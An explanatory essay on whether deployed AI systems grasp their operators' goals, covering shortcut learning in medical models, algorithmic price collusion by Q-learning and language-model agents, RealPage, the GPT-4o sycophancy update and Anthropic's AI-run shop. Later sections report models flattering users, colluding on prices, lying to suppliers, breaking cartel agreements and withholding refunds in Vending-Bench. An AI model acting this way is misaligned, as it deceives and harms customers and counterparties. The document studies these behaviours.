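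*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a similar fault in models for detecting COVID-19. The positive and negative training X-rays often came from different sources, and the models learned differences between those sources, such as text markers at the edge of the image. The models performed worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training images.

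These networks are old for the field, and a newer one might do better. Testing a model at a new hospital is still useful, but the results can mislead in two ways. A model may do worse there because the patients are harder to diagnose, even if it never used a shortcut. And a shortcut will still work at the new hospital if the same pattern holds there. The asthma rule would have passed a test at every hospital that put asthmatics in intensive care. To expose it, researchers would have needed data on asthmatics who went without that care, for instance because the unit was full. They couldn't have created such a group themselves because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, changing people's treatment just to get better data is usually unethical.

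Alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, but the patients were also sicker, which would have increased accurate alerts too. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. That favours sicker patients as the explanation, so the jump is poor evidence that the model had stopped working properly.

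A model that understands a disease should stay accurate when a familiar clue no longer accompanies the cause. If its accuracy drops, that is good evidence that it relied on the clue, provided the tester has ruled out ordinary explanations such as missing data. Staying accurate is weaker evidence of understanding, because the test rules out reliance only on the clue the tester thought of. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to systems that do well under changes to every relevant variable, and no hospital study has come close to testing that.

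### Fewer deaths without better understanding

A model may fail this test and still help patients. The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives concerns a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals that used TREWS and focused on the 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, their risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower if a doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody did (a relative reduction of about 19%).

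Nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response, and all the patients compared had an alert. Staff may have confirmed alerts sooner on well-run wards, or for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, and statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences. The study therefore gives reason to think that a prompt response helps, but it is less informative about how many people would have died without the system.

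Epic defends its first version with similar evidence. After Kamran's study appeared, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that hospitals using the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues describe a study by Cull and others that reported the same 44% figure after comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts made staff look harder for sepsis, staff would have recorded more mild cases, and the death rate would have fallen even if the same number of people died.

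The claim about antibiotics has better support. It appears to come from a randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) in an emergency department, where staff saw a warning flag for some patients and a pharmacist also received a notification. Random assignment rules out most of the problems with the other studies, but the trial can't separate the score's effect from the pharmacist's. The result also may not hold elsewhere, since Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the timing of antibiotics.

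A model can provide this kind of benefit even if it adds nothing to what the doctors already know. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at noon because she suspects sepsis, and is then called to another patient. An alert at one o'clock based only on that order could still get the antibiotics started sooner by reminding her or reaching a colleague. Fewer deaths would show that the alert was useful, but it would take a test like Kamran's to show whether the model could detect sepsis without relying on the doctor's suspicion.

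### The four questions

Epic set the goal by choosing to predict sepsis and deciding how to define it. Hospitals choose how to act on the score. At Michigan, a committee set the threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

An alert can change the model's own inputs within minutes. A nurse who sees one may call a doctor, whose orders enter the record the model uses to calculate its next score. An alert can also help create the case it predicted, because the cultures and antibiotics that follow are part of how Sepsis-3 is identified. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived. The models don't learn to exploit such effects, because they are trained only to match past records.

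Neither version would adapt by itself if alerts began to have different effects. The first has fixed weights, and the second stayed unchanged throughout Dutta's study. If nurses grew so tired of false alarms that they ignored every alert, both versions would still calculate scores the same way. When alerts became a burden in 2020, people at Michigan switched them off.

Little evidence suggests that the first version of the model represented the onset of sepsis rather than doctors' reactions to it. The second version can rank patients accurately before doctors act, so it must have picked up something earlier, perhaps the course of the illness or perhaps only the kind of patient whom doctors later treat. Experienced doctors could help settle this by reviewing the records of patients who never received antibiotics and identifying those who had sepsis. If the model had given those patients high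 scores, it would have detected sepsis that doctors had missed.

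## Pricing algorithms that reach high prices without being told to

Unlike the sepsis models, pricing software can learn to exploit the effects of its own outputs, because the profits it learns from depend partly on how competitors react to its prices. In economists' simulations, two such programs can reach prices well above the competitive level, even though each is rewarded only for its own profit and they cannot send each other messages. Sellers who agreed to charge those prices would be breaking competition law, but when programs arrive at them, it is much less clear that anyone has made an agreement.

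### Why a seller might not cut its price

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products and set their prices simultaneously in each round. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers buy one of the two products or neither. With 100 customers a round, the paper's demand formula gives roughly the profits below.

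| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| The first cuts to 1.66, the second stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both sellers charge the competitive price, 1.47, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price, 1.92.

A seller maximizing only this round's profit should cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and earn 41. But if the other seller responds with a price war that holds both prices at 1.47 for one round before they recover, the first seller gains 7 in the round it cuts and loses 12 in the next. If it values the next round's profit at 95% of this round's, the loss counts as 11.4, so the cut was a mistake. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers sustain high prices this way without talking to each other.

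### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learning program, the kind of reinforcement learner that Kasirzadeh and Evans used as a recommender. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its only input was the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 225 situations, and it stored an estimate for each price in each situation, 3,375 in all. In the main experiment, the program updated one estimate after every round, moving it 15% of the way towards a target equal to the profit it had just earned plus the discount factor, 0.95, times its highest estimate for the next situation. For example, if the old estimate was 600, the profit was 34 and the highest estimate for the next situation was 640, the target was 34 + 0.95 × 640 = 642, so the estimate rose by 15% of 42, to 606.3.

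The programs started with no information about demand. They picked prices at random at first, and did so less often as the rounds went by. A session ended when neither program's best choice in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It ranged from 70% to 90% across the learning and exploration settings they tried, and was 85% in the main experiment. In the table's units, each seller earned about 32 a round. With three sellers the gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

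To check whether the high prices were the result of poor learning, the researchers made collusion pointless or impossible. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't respond to a price cut, made only modest gains. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the gain dropped to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, since the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available prices.

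### The forced price cut

Once the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round, then let it return to its own strategy. The other program followed its learned strategy throughout.

In the next round, the other program also cut its price. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less profit than it would have by keeping its price unchanged.

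Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. They point out that after small forced cuts, both programs went below the forced price before their prices recovered. A simple drift back to the usual price would not obviously produce that further drop. The program that had made the cut also kept its price low as soon as it regained control, as a firm expecting retaliation might.

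### Punishment or a return to habit

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and saw the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, a test Epivent and Lambin had tried earlier. In 960 of the pairs, the rival lowered its price, much as it had after a cut. No documented human cartel has worked by punishing price increases, though theorists can construct an equilibrium in which sellers do so.

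The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it appears, because two fixed strategies with only 225 possible situations must eventually repeat themselves. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, prices still returned exactly to their earlier level after 70% of forced cuts, compared with 99% for trained programs. The trained programs took about 5 rounds to return, instead of 14. But a detour through low prices is still weak evidence that the programs learned to punish, because a table's entries need not change smoothly from one situation to the next.

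A punishment scheme should also make cheating unprofitable. In the new experiment, a one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, close to the original result. But the best long-term plan that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated against each partner's fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already following their best plan in only one pair, whereas Calvano and colleagues had reported that neither program could do better in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check covered only single price changes, not longer plans. Training may also matter, since the average gain was smaller, at 10.4%, in five pairs that they trained to the original stopping rule.

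The researchers also tested whether a real threat would deter the trained programs from cutting prices. They used a scripted opponent that charged a high price until its rival undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut the opponent and started the price war.

High prices in this market are well established, but it is doubtful that a threat of punishment keeps them high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they discover the plans that would be profitable. A theoretical paper, *Learning to Charge More* (2025), is consistent with this. It gives conditions under which Q-learning locks in high prices without any punishment, and others under which it learns to punish permanently.

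### Would this happen outside a simulation?

The programs learn slowly. At mid-range settings they needed 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software in a simulation first. They tested the use of pre-trained software by pairing programs from different sessions. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A firm would still face tens of thousands of rounds of losses in the real market.

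Fifteen prices is also a small number to choose from. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain was still 70% with 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested 100 prices, but their average price was only 24% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If both sellers charged that price, the profit gain would be about 37%. Their result may be lower because they trained the algorithms for two million rounds regardless of the number of prices, and more prices take more exploration to learn.

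Another objection concerns what the programs learn from each round. A Q-learning program normally updates its estimate only for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that if short-sighted programs also update their estimates for the prices they didn't charge, prices fall to the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, attributes the disagreement to how the programs explore, and maintains that programs which explore at random learn genuine collusion. This defends the original result for the kind of program first studied, but a firm that can estimate what other prices would have earned has good reason to use that information, and its software might then compete harder.

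It is also uncertain how many firms use programs like these. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, though most of the experiments use it.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of those that used it. The researchers therefore looked for structural breaks, which are dates when a station's way of setting prices changed abruptly. If a station had changed its price four times a day for years and then, within a week, began changing it ten times a day, software would be a likely explanation. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread, which supports the method,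 though some stations may have changed how they set prices for other reasons.

Stations that buy pricing software may also differ from those that don't. An owner might buy it when she already expects margins to rise, perhaps because a nearby competitor is struggling. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since headquarters is less likely to be reacting to local conditions.

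Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations that had competitors and, where two stations competed, only if both adopted it. If the software had only improved demand forecasts, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors and at stations that adopted it alone. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude that the software may have softened competition.

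This is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices in a real market, but it doesn't show how. Price records show what stations charged, but not how they would have responded if a rival had cut its price. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or their makers may have written a rule telling them to follow a rival's increases.

### RealPage's rent software

RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents. The US Justice Department and several states accused the company of using confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. They did not allege that the software had learned to collude by itself. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still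 active*.

On this account, landlords made the important choices when they decided to hand over their data and use the same adviser as their competitors, and the software need not have learned any strategy of its own. In a separate article, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues discuss ways algorithms can help firms collude without raising any new problem for competition law. RealPage seems to fit that description, since a human consultant working from paper records could have done the same job, though more slowly.

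A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using landlords' confidential data to set rents for others. It has argued that the settlement also ends the states' claims, but the states disagree (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

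Renters sued separately in Tennessee. In October 2026 a federal judge there gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million with dozens of landlords, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) said this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

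The limits on RealPage's data would not have affected the programs in Calvano's experiment. Those programs used only their own profits and their rivals' posted prices, which any customer could have seen.

### Language models as price setters

Language models avoid the long training that makes Q-learning impractical, and several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each firm in Calvano's market. In every round, each model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or that its competitor was a computer.

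The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. The first warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the first version. Under the second, they averaged 28.6 a round, a profit gain of about 55%. A firm could easily choose between these wordings without realising that the choice affects its prices.

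Some of the models' notes contained plans to avoid a price war, but a model's stated reasons don't always drive its choices. To test whether these plans raised prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an earlier round, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Replacing the plan with a sentence about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests also erased the model's other notes, but that can't explain both results, because prices moved in opposite directions.

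The effect is real but small, and retaliation was also mild. With the first version of the instructions, when a competitor's price was 0.10 lower in one round, the algorithm's own price was only about 0.01 lower in the next. Worry about price wars is therefore probably one of several causes of the high prices.

Fish and colleagues repeated the first version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%, so the tendency persisted.

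Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* whether prices stay high when competing firms differ, as real firms do. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, and told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted ones to focus on the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
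| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Keppo found that most differences between sellers weakened the effect, as did having four or more competitors. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also mixed their two sets of instructions and still found high prices, so some differences matter more than others. The petrol study is consistent with most of Keppo's results, since margins rose only when both competitors had adopted pricing software.

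Besides reaching high prices, algorithms can divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models did this when choosing how much of several goods to sell.

### A strategy without a concept of collusion

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible history. Calvano's programs have strategies in this sense, because a table of 3,375 numbers provides such a rule. They have no concept of collusion, since the table records only the competitor's last price and nothing in it represents an agreement, a customer or the law. The programs that undercut a scripted punisher didn't represent what that opponent would do next either. The number for each price is an estimate of the profits that followed when the program charged it, mostly against one particular partner.

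GPT-4 has at least some grasp of what collusion is. When Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no and explained that price-fixing is illegal. Yet models from the same family set prices well above the competitive level. A concept of collusion is therefore neither necessary for high prices nor enough to prevent them. The model may not have connected its pricing with collusion, or it may have judged correctly that setting prices without talking to a competitor is different from forming a cartel.

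Liability under competition law depends mostly on whether sellers made an agreement. Calvano and colleagues write that current policy typically targets only explicit agreements and is fairly lenient towards tacit collusion, partly because tacit collusion is so hard for people to achieve. A shopkeeper who sets high prices on her own has generally broken no law, even if she does it out of greed, but if she fixes prices with a competitor, she can't excuse herself by saying she meant customers no harm.

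Intentions still matter as evidence. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning against adopting pricing software on the understanding that competitors also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. Messages between landlords showing that understanding could help prove an agreement, but two merchants who each bought a language model in good faith would leave no such messages. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* that policy has to change to deal with collusion that software learns without people's knowledge.

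Not knowing what an algorithm is doing may become a weaker excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which the Justice Department official Daniel Glad said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm can test its software before using it, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated market. Forcing a price cut would not be a sufficient test, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that it can easily make habitual pricing look like retaliation. Keppo and colleagues would rather judge the prices themselves, because nobody can verify how executives reason either. That would protect customers better, but it would also penalise firms for high prices that no one had planned, which the law has so far avoided.

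### The four questions

In the experiments, the researchers gave each program the goal of earning profit for its own firm, and nobody gave the programs the goal of high prices for both firms. RealPage and its customers chose what the company's software was for, and the lawsuits were about whether they had jointly chosen higher rents.

A program's price affects its later choices through the competitor's response. In Q-learning, the estimated value of today's price includes expected profits after that response. The price history that a language model receives each round contains the same information.

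Q-learning programs adapt while they are learning. They priced almost competitively when future profits counted for little, and they found new high prices after the researchers gave them new opponents. With learning switched off, they kept following tables that no longer suited their opponents. GPT-4 can adapt without further training because its input includes recent results. In a test with no competitor, it found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds in all three runs, although the researchers never gave it the demand formula. It therefore comes close to passing the causal test for profit, at least in a market this simple.

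The Q-learning table records how much profit has followed each price, but not why. GPT-4 does better, since it can describe a price war and charges more when its notes include an instruction to avoid one. It is less certain whether GPT-4 understands that a price war depends on the competitor reacting to its prices. Researchers could test this by pairing it with a competitor that never changes its price and seeing whether it stops planning for retaliation and begins to undercut.

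## Language models given an operator's goal

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 its pricing goal in plain English, and GPT-4 could answer questions about collusion. Language models are therefore the hardest case for the claim that deployed systems pursue their operators' goals without understanding them. X's ranking model outputs only probabilities, but a language model can define its goal, discuss objections to it and write a plan for reaching it.

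An operator can give a language model a goal by rewarding some responses over others in training, or by writing instructions that the model receives whenever it is in use. OpenAI used training rewards when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025, and it withdrew the update within days. Companies that have put language models in charge of small shops rely mostly on written instructions.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

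On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

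OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. As at X, staff decide how much each signal counts. Unlike X, OpenAI applies its weights during training, so changing them later does not affect a model already in use.

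The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is leaving his job to sell frozen soup by post. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a gushing reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If the primary signal's share drops to 40%, the gushing reply wins by 0.74 to 0.62.

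A thumbs-up is a better proxy than a click in one respect, because the user has deliberately judged the answer. It is close to the stated preferences that Milli and colleagues collected on Twitter. But the user judges the answer when reading it, and the soup seller won't know for months whether the advice was good. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

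Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and launched it based on their response. In that trial, OpenAI measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of responses and usage patterns. Much of this was the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so the trial was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the signal.

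By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the model was misbehaving. They changed its system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery before launches and may block a launch over a model's personality even when the measurements look good.

All of this comes from the company, which calls its assessment early and says only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account describes an experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone, so the signal is a likely but unproven cause. It seems much less likely that the model flattered users because it didn't know what flattery is, because the reward depended on the response. A model that could write an excellent essay on flattery would have received the same push towards the gushing reply.

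### Recommenders that can read a request

Language models are also changing recommender systems. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) compares older score-based recommenders with those built on language models, and separates out "agentic" ones that work through a task in several steps.

| | Score-based | Language model | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from | Logs of past behaviour and fixed facts | The user's request and other text in the prompt | The request, a stored profile and outside sources |
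| Method | Scores and ranks items | Writes a reply, usually without planning | Plans, uses tools, checks the result and revises it |
| Adapts through | Periodic retraining | What the user adds in the conversation | Updates to its memory during and between sessions |

Suppose a couple want a week in Portugal with a toddler for under £2,000. A score-based travel site ranks hotels by how likely similar customers are to book them, and it can't take the toddler into account unless its designers included a feature for that. A language model can read the request and suggest quiet hotels with cots. An agentic recommender could also ask for dates, search for flights and, if the total came to £2,150, look for a cheaper hotel.

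The request gives the model more information about the user's purpose than a history of clicks does. But the operator still trains the model and writes instructions that the couple never see, and the training or the instructions could lead the model to favour hotels that pay commission.

In the position paper *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify (2026) describe an implicit contract in which recommenders optimise and users evaluate. Someone who lets software choose and buy for her also gives up evaluating. They argue that this delegation works best when she can state her preferences in advance, software can check the outcome and a mistake does little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions. A poorly chosen novel does little harm, but no software can check whether the book will move her. Sellers could also write product descriptions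 designed to sway the software.

Evidence of deployment is uneven. Lin and colleagues count roughly 27 to 30 papers on agentic recommenders in 2024 and 90 to 93 in 2025, but these counts measure researchers' interest, not use. They add that many real systems still produce a ranked list as their final output. Abdollahpouri and colleagues write that platforms are opening interfaces for agents and that people increasingly delegate routine decisions, but they are arguing about where recommendation is heading, not measuring it.

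*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google adapted its Gemini language models to nominate videos on YouTube, and reports tests on live traffic. Each video has a short string of codes, and the model writes out the codes of videos to recommend much as it would write words. It learns to do this from records of what people watched. Nobody tells it in English to satisfy the viewer, so its objective still comes from users' behaviour, as it does for YouTube's older recommenders. A recommender built from a language model therefore doesn't necessarily have a goal it could discuss.

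### A real shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office and gave it a goal in words. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, the model was told that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits" and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. It could also email Andon Labs' staff, who restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler.

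Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account.

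Anthropic attributes the model's mistakes to poor tools, trouble keeping track of past events, and its training as a helpful assistant, which probably made it too willing to agree to requests. These are alternatives to the explanation that the model could talk about profit without understanding what profit depends on.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which supports these explanations to some extent. Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave them a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. It also instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the instruction to research first one of the most effective changes, but the company changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period,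 so the results can't show how much each contributed.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, named Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. In one case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

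Customers also found ways to exploit the shopkeeper. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters run the experiment in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went bankrupt. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, and so acted more like "a friend who just wants to be nice" than like traders.

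Andon Labs has since opened a larger shop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that its AI manager, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna hired staff but mishandled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A new shop with a human manager might also lose money in its first months, so the losses are weak evidence about Luna's abilities. The forgotten policy is stronger evidence, because a manager who forgets her own rules will apply them unevenly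 however well she understands running a shop.

### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives each model $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to keep in place. Over a simulated year, the model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business. Andon Labs tells the model that it works for a vending company and will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

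Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three new models with earlier ones. Each model runs a vending machine, either alone or, in tests Andon Labs calls the arena, in competition with other models at the same location. The balances below are averages from the solo tests, while the conduct described comes from both kinds of test.

| Model | Maker | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
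|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

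Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made up the false one. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. It had asked its existing supplier for that price and been refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as the prices charged by a distributor that had since closed.

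Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier arena test, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 as well, and Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Over the whole series, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed them.

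Unlike Calvano's Q-learning programs, the vending models negotiated a minimum price in writing. If real firms did this, prosecutors would have the emails.

GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so models did not need to deceive anyone to do well under the instructions. All the models had the same goal, so differences in training probably explain more of the variation in conduct. Each average comes from only five or six runs, so the order of models with similar balances could easily change.

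The results are also weak evidence about how these models would behave in a real shop. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. In Anthropic's real shop, Claude models made the opposite mistake and gave customers too much. The two settings differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this contrast. The real shop used older models, and its customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing how much they could get away with.

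### What the models grasp

Searle would deny that any of these models understands profit, whatever it does, and Dennett would expect their skill to exceed their comprehension. Tests that a model cannot pass just by knowing the right words give an operator more useful evidence.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which in Newton's mechanics is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law from predicting orbits should have needed few examples. But its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were nothing like Newton's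 and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

That model was not trained on text, so the researchers also tested three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one some of the forces and asked for the rest. These models could certainly have stated Newton's law, but their answers did not follow it either.

The orbit experiment is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without understanding the mechanics. The transformer may still have learned something general, though. Planets move in near-ellipses, and a model that had learned the geometry of ellipses could predict the next position without any notion of force. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't imply that the transformer needed a notion of force, because the transformer's task never changed.

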